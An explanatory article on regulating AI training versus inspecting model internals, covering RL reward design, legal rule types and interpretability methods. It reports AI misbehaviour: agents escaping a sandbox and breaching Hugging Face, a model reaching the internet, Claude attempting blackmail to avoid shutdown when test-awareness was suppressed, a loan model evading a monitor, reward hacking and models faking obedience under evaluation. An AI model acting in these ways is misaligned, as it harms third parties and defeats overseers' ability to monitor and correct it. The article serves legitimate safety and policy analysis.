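# Regulating how AI models are trained instead of inspecting what is inside them

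## What does it mean to regulate how a model is trained?

Regulating training means placing legal requirements on how a developer makes an artificial intelligence (AI) model. These requirements can cover which data the developer may use, what counts as success during training, and how long the practice tasks may run. The usual alternative is to regulate the finished model, which an inspector could check by testing what it does or by examining its inner workings. Some researchers and lawyers prefer rules on training because people write the training process and can read it, whereas nobody can fully read the network it produces.

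### How developers make a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network: a very long calculation that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as the next word. Engineers choose the shape of the calculation but not the numbers in it, called weights. A large model can have trillions of them. As the policy writer Dean Ball explains in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, the weights start out random. The network predicts the next word in a piece of text, and when it is wrong, the weights change so that the next prediction will be a little better. After many repetitions over a large amount of text, the network predicts well. In Ball's summary, developers grow neural networks more than they design them.

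The objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, here the prediction error. The training algorithm is the rule for changing the weights. In its simplest form, it applies the same formula to every weight in the network, replacing *w* with *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error, ∂*L*/∂*w* measures how the error responds to a small change in that weight, and *η* is a step size that the developer picks.

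After this stage, a model does little besides continue text. Developers then train it further on examples they have selected, such as good answers to questions or recordings of a task done well. Like the first stage, this is imitation learning, because the objective is still to reproduce the data. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model acts and receives a score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. In RL, the developer supplies only the tasks and the scoring, not examples of the behaviour, so the model learns from its own attempts and can behave in ways that surprise the people who set up the scoring.

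The training procedure is all of this together: data, algorithm, objective, reward, task environments and the order of the stages.

### One coding agent, on paper and in numbers

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes using RL to train a coding agent, a model that finds and repairs software faults by itself. Each task gives the agent a real software project and a written problem report, called an issue. The agent reads the code, edits it and submits a repair. It receives a reward of 1 if the repair passes all of a set of tests that the agent never sees, and 0 otherwise.

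The agent attempts each task eight times, and the training algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the average of all eight. If two attempts pass and six fail, the average reward is 0.25, so a passing attempt is 0.75 above the average and a failing one is 0.25 below it. The algorithm then makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

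A training record is the set of documents, code and logs that shows how a training run went. For this agent, the main entries would be these:

| Entry | What the record would state |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3.5-9B, with about 9 billion weights |
| Data | 512 tasks per training set, from SWE-Gym, a collection of issues on the code-sharing site GitHub |
| Scoring | Hidden tests; reward of 1 or 0 |
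| Amount of practice | 80 steps of 16 tasks, with 8 attempts at each: 10,240 attempts |
| Episode length | Up to 80 tool calls and a context of 128,000 tokens (word fragments) |
| Compute | 8 processors (GPUs); 168 to 401 GPU-hours per run |

Someone who has never programmed can learn from this table what the agent practised, what earned a reward and how long a single attempt could last. Such records can also be compared. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a larger coding agent, trained on 4,578 tasks with 64 GPUs for six to eight days. That is between 9,000 and 12,500 GPU-hours, more than twenty times the figure for Zhang and colleagues' agent, although GPU-hours on different chips are only roughly comparable. The scoring entry for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) would be different, because most of the tasks in one of its training stages had no working environment for running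 tests and the developers had another AI model grade the repairs. A regulator worried about AI systems grading each other's work could learn this from that entry.

The finished agent, by contrast, is a list of some nine billion unlabelled numbers, called weights. The weights and the activity they produce while the model runs make up its internals, and interpretability is the research field that tries to explain the model's behaviour from them. As Ball points out, researchers can measure everything inside a neural network with perfect precision and still lack an explanation of what it does. This is partly because the world contains far more concepts than the network has units to store them in, so training packs several concepts into the same unit.

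A training procedure can be readable and still be faulty. Zhang and colleagues had AI models from two companies examine the hidden tests for 2,001 tasks and write alternative repairs to run against them. In 55% of the tasks, at least one test rejected a correct repair. For example, one issue from the data-analysis library pandas asked for a warning message without specifying its wording, but the hidden test accepted only the exact sentence that the project's own programmers had written. In one group of eight attempts, all eight added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the sentence earned the reward, and four others failed on the wording alone. The 55% is approximate because these verdicts rest largely on AI judgement (when two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect test conditions by hand, they both agreed on 33). Someone reading the training record would have learned that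 hidden tests decide the reward, but not that the tests were faulty.

### Where a rule can attach

The law can regulate a model at four points: the resources that go into it, the training procedure, the internals of the finished model, and its behaviour.

Resources are the easiest to count. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, but nobody can tell from it what the training was for. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that compute and model size do not correspond to any particular application of concern, and that rules based on such properties tend to be broad and shallow. In the coding example, counting GPU-hours would not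 distinguish a run on sound tests from a run on broken ones.

Rules can go further and govern the training procedure itself. The European Union's AI Act already contains one such rule, a standard for the statistical properties of the data used to develop certain AI tools. A proposed ban on some kinds of planning agent, based on how developers train them, would be another.

A rule on internals would require the developer or an examiner to show, from the model's weights and their activity, that the model has or lacks some property, such as a hidden aim. There is demand for such a rule. Ball quotes a US Senate policy roadmap warning that opaque systems may be unacceptable wherever the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works.

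The remaining option is to test behaviour, as most product regulation does, which doesn't require looking inside the product. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), the law professor Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum think it reasonable to hold an AI-assisted car brake to the same test as any other brake. They expect much more trouble with general-purpose models, because nobody can list in advance everything people will use them for.

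### Three kinds of rule

After choosing where a rule applies, regulators must still decide what it requires. In *Regulating Machine Learning*, Coglianese (2023) distinguishes three kinds of requirement, and most of the disagreement about training rules depends on which kind people have in mind.

Under a design rule, which Coglianese calls "prescriptive", the regulator tells firms how to build a product. Firms know exactly what they must do, and an inspector can check that they did it. But the regulator has to know the right design, and Coglianese thinks regulators will almost surely never have the capacity to tell firms how to design, train and use their algorithms. A design rule can also fail to achieve its purpose. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on racial variables in training data, under which a model may still learn to discriminate by using postal codes, which correlate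 with race.

The coding agent is a second case. Some developers discard tasks that a model never solves, and a regulator might well have required this because it looks sensible. Zhang and colleagues found that 74% of the never-solved tasks in their unaudited training set had a test that rejects correct repairs. But these tasks hardly affect the agent, because training compares its eight attempts at a task, and when all eight fail there is nothing to compare. The agent is affected by the broken tasks it sometimes solves, and the filter keeps all of those. Averaged over two benchmarks, agents trained with the filter gained 0.9 percentage points over the starting model, against 1.4 without the filter and 3.9 on tasks that had passed the audit. With three runs per set on a single small model, the gap between 0.9 and 1.4 is too small to be meaningful. A developer could therefore have complied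 fully with the rule and fixed almost none of the problem.

Under a performance rule, the regulator sets an outcome and lets the firm decide how to reach it. This gives engineers room to find better methods, provided the regulator can define the outcome precisely and measure it. Voluntary guidelines for AI tend to call for systems that are "fair" or "safe", and Coglianese asks how safe is safe enough.

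Management-based rules require a firm to look for risks, plan against them, keep records and, in many versions, let an auditor inspect those records. Regulators have used this approach for food and chemical plants, where every facility differs and the firm knows its own hazards best. Coglianese and Crum cite research that links planning requirements to lower toxic air pollution in some US states and to fewer foodborne illnesses. The known danger is that firms may take the process seriously at first but later reduce it to what Coglianese calls "rote paperwork exercises". The evidence is also hard to apply to AI. Officials can tell whether plans for food and chemical plants are working by counting illnesses and measuring pollution, but they would have little to count for a harm that is rare or has not happened yet.

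All three kinds of rule can apply to training. For the coding agent, a design rule might require the developer to run every hidden test on a second, independently written repair. A performance rule might cap the share of tests that reject correct repairs at 5%. A management-based rule might require the developer to search for faults in its reward and document what it found and changed. Applying the 5% cap requires someone to judge which repairs are correct, so it is less firm than it looks. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, the two families of AI judges still disagreed about 128 of the 1,091 tasks with a faulty-test verdict.

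Coglianese and Crum (2024) make the fullest legal argument for attention to training in *Taking Training Seriously*. They hold that training is arguably the only time when people can influence what a model teaches itself, so tests and disclosures after training come too late for high-stakes uses. They describe how experts can intervene through the training data, the network's architecture, or the objective. One of their examples is an image classifier whose objective penalises both wrong answers and reliance on parts of the image that human experts would ignore.

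The paper acknowledges that expert annotation is expensive, that a radiologist's mistakes pass into the model, and that human skill may limit the model's. To penalise a model for relying on the wrong part of its input, the developer must also be able to tell which part it is relying on. The methods for doing so are themselves a form of interpretability, and researchers dispute their accuracy. A training rule of this sort would therefore share this weakness with inspection. The paper's worked examples are also all vision models, which are very different from an agent that spends 80 steps rewriting software.

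Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, regard prescriptive rules on how developers design and train general-purpose models as infeasible. They instead want the law to impose management duties that leave the firm to choose its training methods and hold it responsible for them. A ban on a particular reward or task length is the kind of rule they reject, though they agree with supporters of such bans that training deserves scrutiny.

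### Two claims that can come apart

The case for regulating how models are trained instead of inspecting their internals rests on two claims. The first is that no examiner will be able to show from a model's weights and activity whether it is safe, to a standard that a regulator or court could rely on. The second is that rules on the training procedure can take the place of inspection.

If inspection fails, it doesn't follow that training rules will work. Even if nobody ever learns to read the coding agent's nine billion weights, the fault in the pandas task will be no easier to see in the training record. Zhang and colleagues found it only by writing other repairs and running them. Good inspection would not make training rules pointless either, because a rule on rewards takes effect before there is a model to inspect. Both approaches might fail, and regulators would then have to rely on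 counting compute and testing behaviour.

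## Why is inspection of a model's internals expected to fail as a legal test?

A legal test decides whether a firm may sell its product, so firms that fail will challenge the test. To defend the test, a regulator needs a definition of the property being tested and a measured error rate. Two competent examiners should also reach the same result on the same product, and a firm should not be able to pass by preparing for the test instead of fixing the product.

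Car crash tests come close to meeting these requirements because they are based on a physical theory, as *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) explains. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h will also protect them at lower speeds, where the deceleration is smaller. One test therefore covers many crashes that nobody has staged. Examiners of neural networks have no such theory for predicting how a model with certain internals will act in a new situation.

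Examiners also do not reliably agree with each other. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined whether analysts using the same tool on the same model would produce the same technical description, which the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The tool looks for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for a particular behaviour. Analysts must choose its settings, so Mahale tried thousands of combinations of settings found in published software. On a small language model doing a single grammatical task, two combinations picked at random led to different descriptions 73% of the time. The most common description placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

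Mahale suggests that a description is fit to file only if a large majority of defensible settings, at the very least 80%, lead to it. In the study, 41% led to the most common description. A regulator could prescribe the settings, but fixing the most influential one only reduced disagreement to 59%. Fixing all of them would make examiners agree, but the description they agreed on could still be wrong. The study covers one old, small model, and Mahale makes no claim about larger ones.

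### Defining the property

Many people want to look inside models to find deception, since a model that hides its aims might behave perfectly during tests. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. This definition depends on the model's beliefs and goals, and nobody can yet say which patterns of activity in a language model amount to a belief or a goal.

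The paper borrows a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators through its shape and cannot stop doing so. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. Only the poker player's deception is strategic, because the player bluffs for the sake of what the bluff will make an opponent think, and would play differently against an opponent who thought differently.

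AI models are hard to place on this scale. One of the paper's examples is a model trained by reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began describing applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. It might have planned to get around the monitor, or it might have picked up a habit, as the opossum's species did. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit but say that only further investigation could confirm this.

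Test scenarios also make it harder to tell whether a model is lying. Researchers often try to get a model to lie by placing it in a fictional situation, where it may only be playing the role they gave it. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answer is not necessarily a lie.

One answer is to define something narrower. A regulator worried about biased loans can prohibit the bias and ignore the motive. Researchers can also look for statements that the model itself represents as false, whatever its reasons for making them, although Smith and colleagues point out that this still requires knowing what the model believes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly says that fully understanding agents that work for long periods is far beyond current capabilities, but that it is feasible to study particular mechanisms, such as those involved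 in following harmful instructions or suppressing oversight.

Courts infer from conduct whether people meant to deceive, without scanning their brains. Smith and colleagues recommend testing models in a similar way, by changing the scenario slightly and seeing whether the behaviour changes with what the model has reason to believe. But this is largely an experiment on behaviour, and if it can settle whether a model meant to deceive, there is much less reason for a legal test of internals.

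### Several concepts in one unit

Even with an agreed definition, an examiner would have to find the property among the model's numbers. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes how early researchers found units in image models that each stood for one thing, such as a car. They found a few such units in language models, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. Researchers use the term "superposition" for this packing of several concepts into one unit.

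A network with two units can store three concepts, for instance, by giving each a different combination of activity:

| Concepts present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Medicine | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Deceit | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| French and medicine | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 helps represent all three concepts, and deceit is spread over both units. An examiner who saw only that unit 1 was at −0.5 could not tell medicine from deceit. To check for a concept, the examiner has to multiply each unit's activity by the concept's number for that unit and add the results. When only deceit is present, this gives 1 for deceit and −0.5 for each of the others, which the examiner can treat as absent. The method works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together. When all three do, their contributions cancel and the network looks exactly as it does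 when none is present. A real network has many more units, so complete cancellation is unlikely, but its concepts still interfere with each other.

Researchers have partly untangled superposition by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Amodei reports that Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case the list covers at most about 3% of them. An examiner looking for one property doesn't need a complete list, but if the property isn't on the list, the examiner cannot tell whether it is absent from the model or the method failed to find it.

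### Proving that nothing is there

Regulators would mostly want inspection to support the conclusion that a model lacks something, such as a hidden aim. Neel Nanda, who runs the Google DeepMind team that studies models' internal mechanisms, considers the difficulty of supporting such a conclusion one of the main obstacles. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he asks how an examiner who found nothing could know that they hadn't just missed it, and whether they would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99%. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model does have bad aims. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) also describes making credible claims that dangerous mechanisms are absent as a central challenge for regulation, which researchers have largely not solved even for models with public weights.

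A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. This would remove anything hidden in the remaining 0.1% without requiring proof that the model contained nothing hidden. Another commenter replied that, as far as they knew, no explanation accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. Another reply suggested that many pieces that each made sense alone might still produce something unexpected in combination.

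Proving mathematically how a model behaves on every possible input would also remove the need to search, but Stanovsky and colleagues point out that it is computationally intractable to verify even that a large language model will start every sentence with a capital letter. They class the task as NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. Theorems based on standard cryptographic assumptions also show that a developer can deliberately plant some hidden behaviours that no efficient inspection will find.

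The law could allow for this imbalance by letting a positive finding delay a release and giving a negative finding no weight. The regulator would still have to convince a court that a positive finding was correct, and a commenter on Nanda's post doubted that anyone could persuade others that a model was deceptive without evidence from its behaviour. A developer with a product to sell would be especially hard to persuade.

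### Test cases with known answers

To measure how often a test is wrong, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. Smith and colleagues argued in November 2025 that researchers had no examples of strategic deception they could label with confidence. Researchers therefore create test cases by training a model to have a hidden fault and challenging others to find it. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault and several other teams identified it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

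Suppose an inspection method catches all of 20 planted cases. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of 20 catches in a row is (1 − *m*)^20. This chance falls to 5% when *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.14. At the usual 95% confidence level, the method could therefore still miss about 14% of cases. To bring this limit down to 1%, it would have to catch 299 cases without a miss, and for 0.1% it would need almost 3,000. By the same arithmetic, if 20 honest models all pass, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%.

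These limits hold only if the planted cases resemble the natural ones. For example, researchers have trained models to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. Such a model may be acting more by reflex than by deliberate deception, so a method that catches 3,000 planted cases of this kind might still miss a model that plans.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways to get better cases, and find all of them worth pursuing but none sufficient by itself. Researchers could use a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to decide whether it was being deceptive. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models but possibly not for future ones. Researchers could also collect cases from real use, or hope that a detector trained on simple deception will recognise complex deception, as has happened with other skills in machine learning.

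*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) proposes an easier check on false alarms, which is to apply each method to a randomised copy of the model as well and count only the findings that stand out from the results on that copy. Many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a similar error in neuroscience. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent signs of social emotion, because the analysis methods in common use at the time made many comparisons without correcting for chance matches. A regulator could require this comparison with a randomised copy today, though the paper calls it a very low bar.

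### A test that developers train against

Once a firm's sales depend on a test, its engineers will work to pass it. Stanovsky and colleagues warn that if developers keep modifying a model until it passes, the model will fit the test but may fail elsewhere. They say this has happened even with tests whose contents were secret. They are writing about behavioural tests, but the same reasoning applies to inspecting a model's internals.

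Inspection can pass a deceptive model even if the developer doesn't cheat. Suppose a training procedure always produces a deceptive model and inspection misses 14% of them. If the developer trains ten versions and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.86^10, or about 78%. The inspector of that version would see a clean result, and only the training record would show any versions that failed.

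Nanda thinks a capable AI system might also learn to arrange its internal computation so that particular tools could not read it, though he expects this to be harder than faking its outputs.

Another commenter on Nanda's post observed that companies put a great deal of effort into making a model's outputs sound friendly, so its internals may be more reliable evidence. This is plausible as long as developers don't train the internals to look innocent, but a legal test would give them a reason to do so. A regulator could keep its inspection methods secret or forbid developers to use them during training. Under a ban, which would itself be a rule on training, inspection would be reliable only if someone could check how the developer trained the model.

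### What Nanda concludes

Nanda's conclusion is narrower than his title suggests. He does not expect current lines of research to produce highly reliable methods, "with interpretability or otherwise", for evaluating or monitoring superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than people). He roughly defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He thinks behavioural methods also fall short, because models can already detect evaluations and might fake obedience. He used to believe interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but now thinks he had noticed the deep flaws in behavioural testing while overlooking equally serious ones in interpretability.

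He is quite uncertain about the forecast, partly because large numbers of AI researchers working on the problem might find something that people have not. He is firmer about probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity. When a commenter cited a probe with 95–99% accuracy, he replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on new generations of models in unfamiliar situations.

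Nanda still thinks inspection is worthwhile. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would be incredibly helpful, and he called himself a convert to probes. He wants several imperfect safeguards in layers, with a probe that takes little compute running all the time and more intensive checks when it flags something. Layers help most when they fail on different cases. Two checks that each miss 14% of bad models will together miss about 2% if their misses are independent, but still 14% if they miss the same models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda explained that his team had given up on fully reverse-engineering models and now preferred work it could test on current models.

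The law also uses a different standard from Nanda's. A legal test needs a known error rate that people are willing to accept, and for many purposes reliability well below 99.9% could be enough. His argument is strong against certifying a very advanced model as safe, but much weaker against a regulator using inspection as one piece of evidence about a present-day model. The bigger difficulty there is that nobody knows the error rate.

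### The case for inspection

Amodei considers behavioural testing weak because examiners looking for deceit cannot rely on what the model shows them. He compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He wants something like a medical scan that has a high probability of revealing many kinds of problem, including a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again. In April 2025, he bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He worried that very powerful AI might arrive first.

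Yet Amodei opposes making such scans compulsory for now, because it is "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He wants the law to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. He argues for funding and speeding up the research, but at present he agrees with the sceptics about a legal test.

*Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) proposes inspection as the source of evidence for audits, certification and insurance. It argues that tracing which parts of a network cause a behaviour would give auditors evidence they could reproduce, but concedes that many existing methods produce explanations of a model without strong evidence that they are true. Mahale's results are a problem for this proposal because it expects inspections to be reproducible at the level of circuits. *Open Problems in Mechanistic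 Interpretability* (2025) lists similar uses, such as checking whether companies comply with regulation or states comply with a future treaty, but regards these as speculative until researchers solve the technical problems.

Inspection could also enter the law without a mandate. According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), existing rules require transparency but don't specify the method, so a firm may offer an analysis of its model's internals as evidence. A regulator would then have to decide how much to rely on that analysis. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which is about medical AI, recommends asking for experimental evidence that the tool helps people find and correct errors. This test is less demanding than proving a model safe, and researchers can run it because in medicine they can often establish what the right answer was.

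Stanovsky and colleagues make the strongest claim for interpretability, that regulators cannot assure the safety of AI in advance without it. They imagine a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. In the regulator's test, every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help" and no safe one does. A toy that has learned only to refuse requests containing that word will pass, but it will still tell a child how to build a bomb if the child's request doesn't include "help". To rule this out, the regulator would have to know why the toy refuses.

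They also find that current interpretability research cannot supply this knowledge, so they propose rules that depend only on how a model is used. A person would have to approve every decision in high-risk uses such as medical devices, while games and spam filters would carry warning labels. They do not think that full disclosure of the training data, the network's design and the evaluations would provide the missing knowledge either. Someone who studied the toy's training record might notice that "help" and danger usually appeared together in the data, but would still not know whether the toy had learned to recognise the danger or the word.

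## What has inspection of internals found so far?

Nobody has built an inspection that can certify a model as safe, but researchers have tested several methods on narrower tasks, such as flagging a suspicious action or finding a fault that a colleague planted. Results vary widely by task. OpenAI already screens its own AI agents with classifiers that monitor the agents' internal activity, while methods for explaining how a model reached an answer work only some of the time.

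### Probes

The simplest method is the linear probe, a formula that scores a model's activity for one property. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains it with an imaginary model of three units. A researcher gives the model many texts about cats and uses the average activity of each unit (0.8, 0 and 0.35) as the probe.

To check a new text, the researcher multiplies each unit's activity by the matching number and adds the results. A text with activity of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4 scores 0.70, while one with activity of 0, 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.035, so only the first is likely to be about cats. In practice, researchers usually also collect texts without the concept, and fit the numbers to make the two groups' scores as different as possible. They then choose a cut-off score, and a lower cut-off catches more cases but raises more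 false alarms.

A probe takes little compute to run, but it needs labelled examples, so researchers can only use it to look for things they have already thought of. One of these is reward hacking, where a model earns reward by cheating on the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect the signal while the model is working. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so the result would be more convincing if an independent group repeated it.

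### Alarms at OpenAI

OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August 2026, after a group of its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, classifiers now check the internal activity behind every token that a monitored model produces. When they flag something, automated investigators review the agent's actions and any available reasoning for signs such as data theft or attempts to bypass safeguards.

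OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. It expects staff to pause the activity behind a likely serious violation unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In August, the requirement covered all tool-using RL training and evaluation of models at least as capable as Sol, and all tool use by a stronger model, Astra. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

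The strongest evidence against general pessimism about inspection is that a company with a lot to lose has found internal activity informative enough to help decide, at scale, which of its agents' actions deserve a closer look.

However, it is much easier to build a probe that flags possible danger than one that can certify a model as safe. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a probe catches 95% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, it will flag 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct. The probe is still useful to investigators, because they can check about 10,000 actions instead of a million and discard the false alarms. But a regulator could not refuse a licence because of one flag, or grant a licence because there were no flags, since the probe misses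 five of the dangerous actions.

An alarm also concerns a single episode that has already begun, while a certificate would have to cover everything the model might do after release.

Probes play a smaller part in OpenAI's later account than the August announcement suggested. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes the four layers of monitoring that OpenAI set out on 29 October. Probes form the first layer, and OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity they clear to the second layer. This recheck lets OpenAI estimate how much the probes miss, which is the number a legal test would need.

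But OpenAI doesn't use the probes on some of its riskiest work: its largest RL runs and the internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. This work goes straight to an AI reviewer that reads the agent's conversations, reasoning and tool use.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with the new safeguards in place. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them), and more than 30 hours before the point when they had breached Hugging Face. In September, a model reached the live internet during training. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Both results are for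 all the layers together, and probes may have played no part in the September detection.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few items from a long list, would find concepts that nobody had thought to look for. In a common version, an encoder turns the activity *x* into a much longer list of numbers *f*, and a decoder turns *f* back into an approximation *x̂*. Training minimises

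‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* · Σ|*f*ᵢ|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises large entries in *f*, which pushes most of them to zero. The number *λ* sets the balance between the two. Researchers then label each entry by looking at the texts that activate it.

These labels are guesses, and some have turned out to be poor. Astral Codex Ten describes an entry that researchers had taken to mean "God", but which might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. An examiner who relied on such a label to report that a model was "thinking about deception" would have trouble defending that finding under cross-examination.

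*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how many features sparse autoencoders recover from artificial data built from known features. They recovered only 9%. Real models may be easier or harder, but nobody can run the same check on them because their true features are unknown.

Earlier comparisons on real models were also discouraging. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the examples used to build the detector. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which is partly why the team gave basic research on them a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoders at first looked promising on several tasks, such as spotting poor-quality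 datasets, but that simpler methods achieved similar results.

These comparisons somewhat favour probes, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. Autoencoders might still be worth using when an auditor doesn't know what to look for and has no labelled examples. Audits of models with unknown faults test this better.

### Tracing a single answer

An autoencoder lists the concepts active at one moment but does not show how one leads to another. Attribution graphs attempt to show this. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues first train a replacement for parts of the network. The replacement does approximately the same calculation, but with units people can label. They then run a prompt through it, trace how much each unit contributes to later units and to the answer, and draw the contributions as a graph. For a question about the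 capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might lead from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin".

When Anthropic researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the share is hard to quantify precisely. The examples they published come from that quarter. The method failed partly because the original graphs left out how the model chooses which earlier words to attend to, which was the crucial step for many prompts. Later work has started to address this omission.

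Even a satisfying graph explains only one answer to one prompt, and it describes a replacement model that approximates the real one. Researchers can check the graph by changing the corresponding activity in the real model and seeing whether the answer changes as predicted. A firm could still reasonably object to an unfavourable graph because the regulator had examined a different network.

### Putting activity into words

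Newer methods translate internal activity into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens. For each layer of the network, the researchers calculate how a small change in activity would affect the final layer, and average this over 1,000 texts to get a matrix *J*. Given some activity *h*, the lens computes

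scores = *W* · norm(*J* · *h*)

where norm rescales the numbers and *W* is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activity into a score for each word. The top of the resulting list contains the words that this activity tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many texts removes effects that are peculiar to one of them.

The researchers applied the lens to a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an office assistant, learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens listed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the components of the model's activity that corresponded to "fake" and similar words. After that, the model wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted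 blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

The ordinary behavioural test had therefore given too favourable a result, and the researchers had to intervene on the model's internals to find this out. But in most runs the model had already written that it suspected it was being tested, so anyone who read its reasoning would have had grounds to doubt the result.

The same researchers examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and, even after safety training, misbehaved when it worked as a coding agent. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "secretly" and "fraud" ranked high at the start of its answers, while almost no such words did in a clean version of the model. But these words were already prominent in an earlier version trained only on documents about cheating, before any RL. They may partly reflect those documents rather than what the model was going to do, which would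 cause false alarms.

If the lens found no sign of bad aims in a model, that would be weak evidence that the model has none. The words the lens finds account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity, and the basic version cannot represent a concept that takes more than one token to write. The researchers do not claim that all strategic thinking passes through this part of the activity, and they suggest that a well-practised bad behaviour might not.

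Developers can also influence what the lens displays. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when it was interrupted and asked for them. Afterwards, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens during uninterrupted tasks. The model's behaviour also improved, so in this case the words were a fair sign of a real change. A firm preparing for a legal test might look for training that changed the words without changing the behaviour.

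Another method describes a model's internal activity in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe a piece of activity in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

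This procedure does not directly reward a description for being true. A description can contain a false detail and still help the second copy, so an examiner would need to confirm each important statement in some other way, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did for their case studies. They did find, however, that descriptions become more informative during training.

### Audits of models with planted faults

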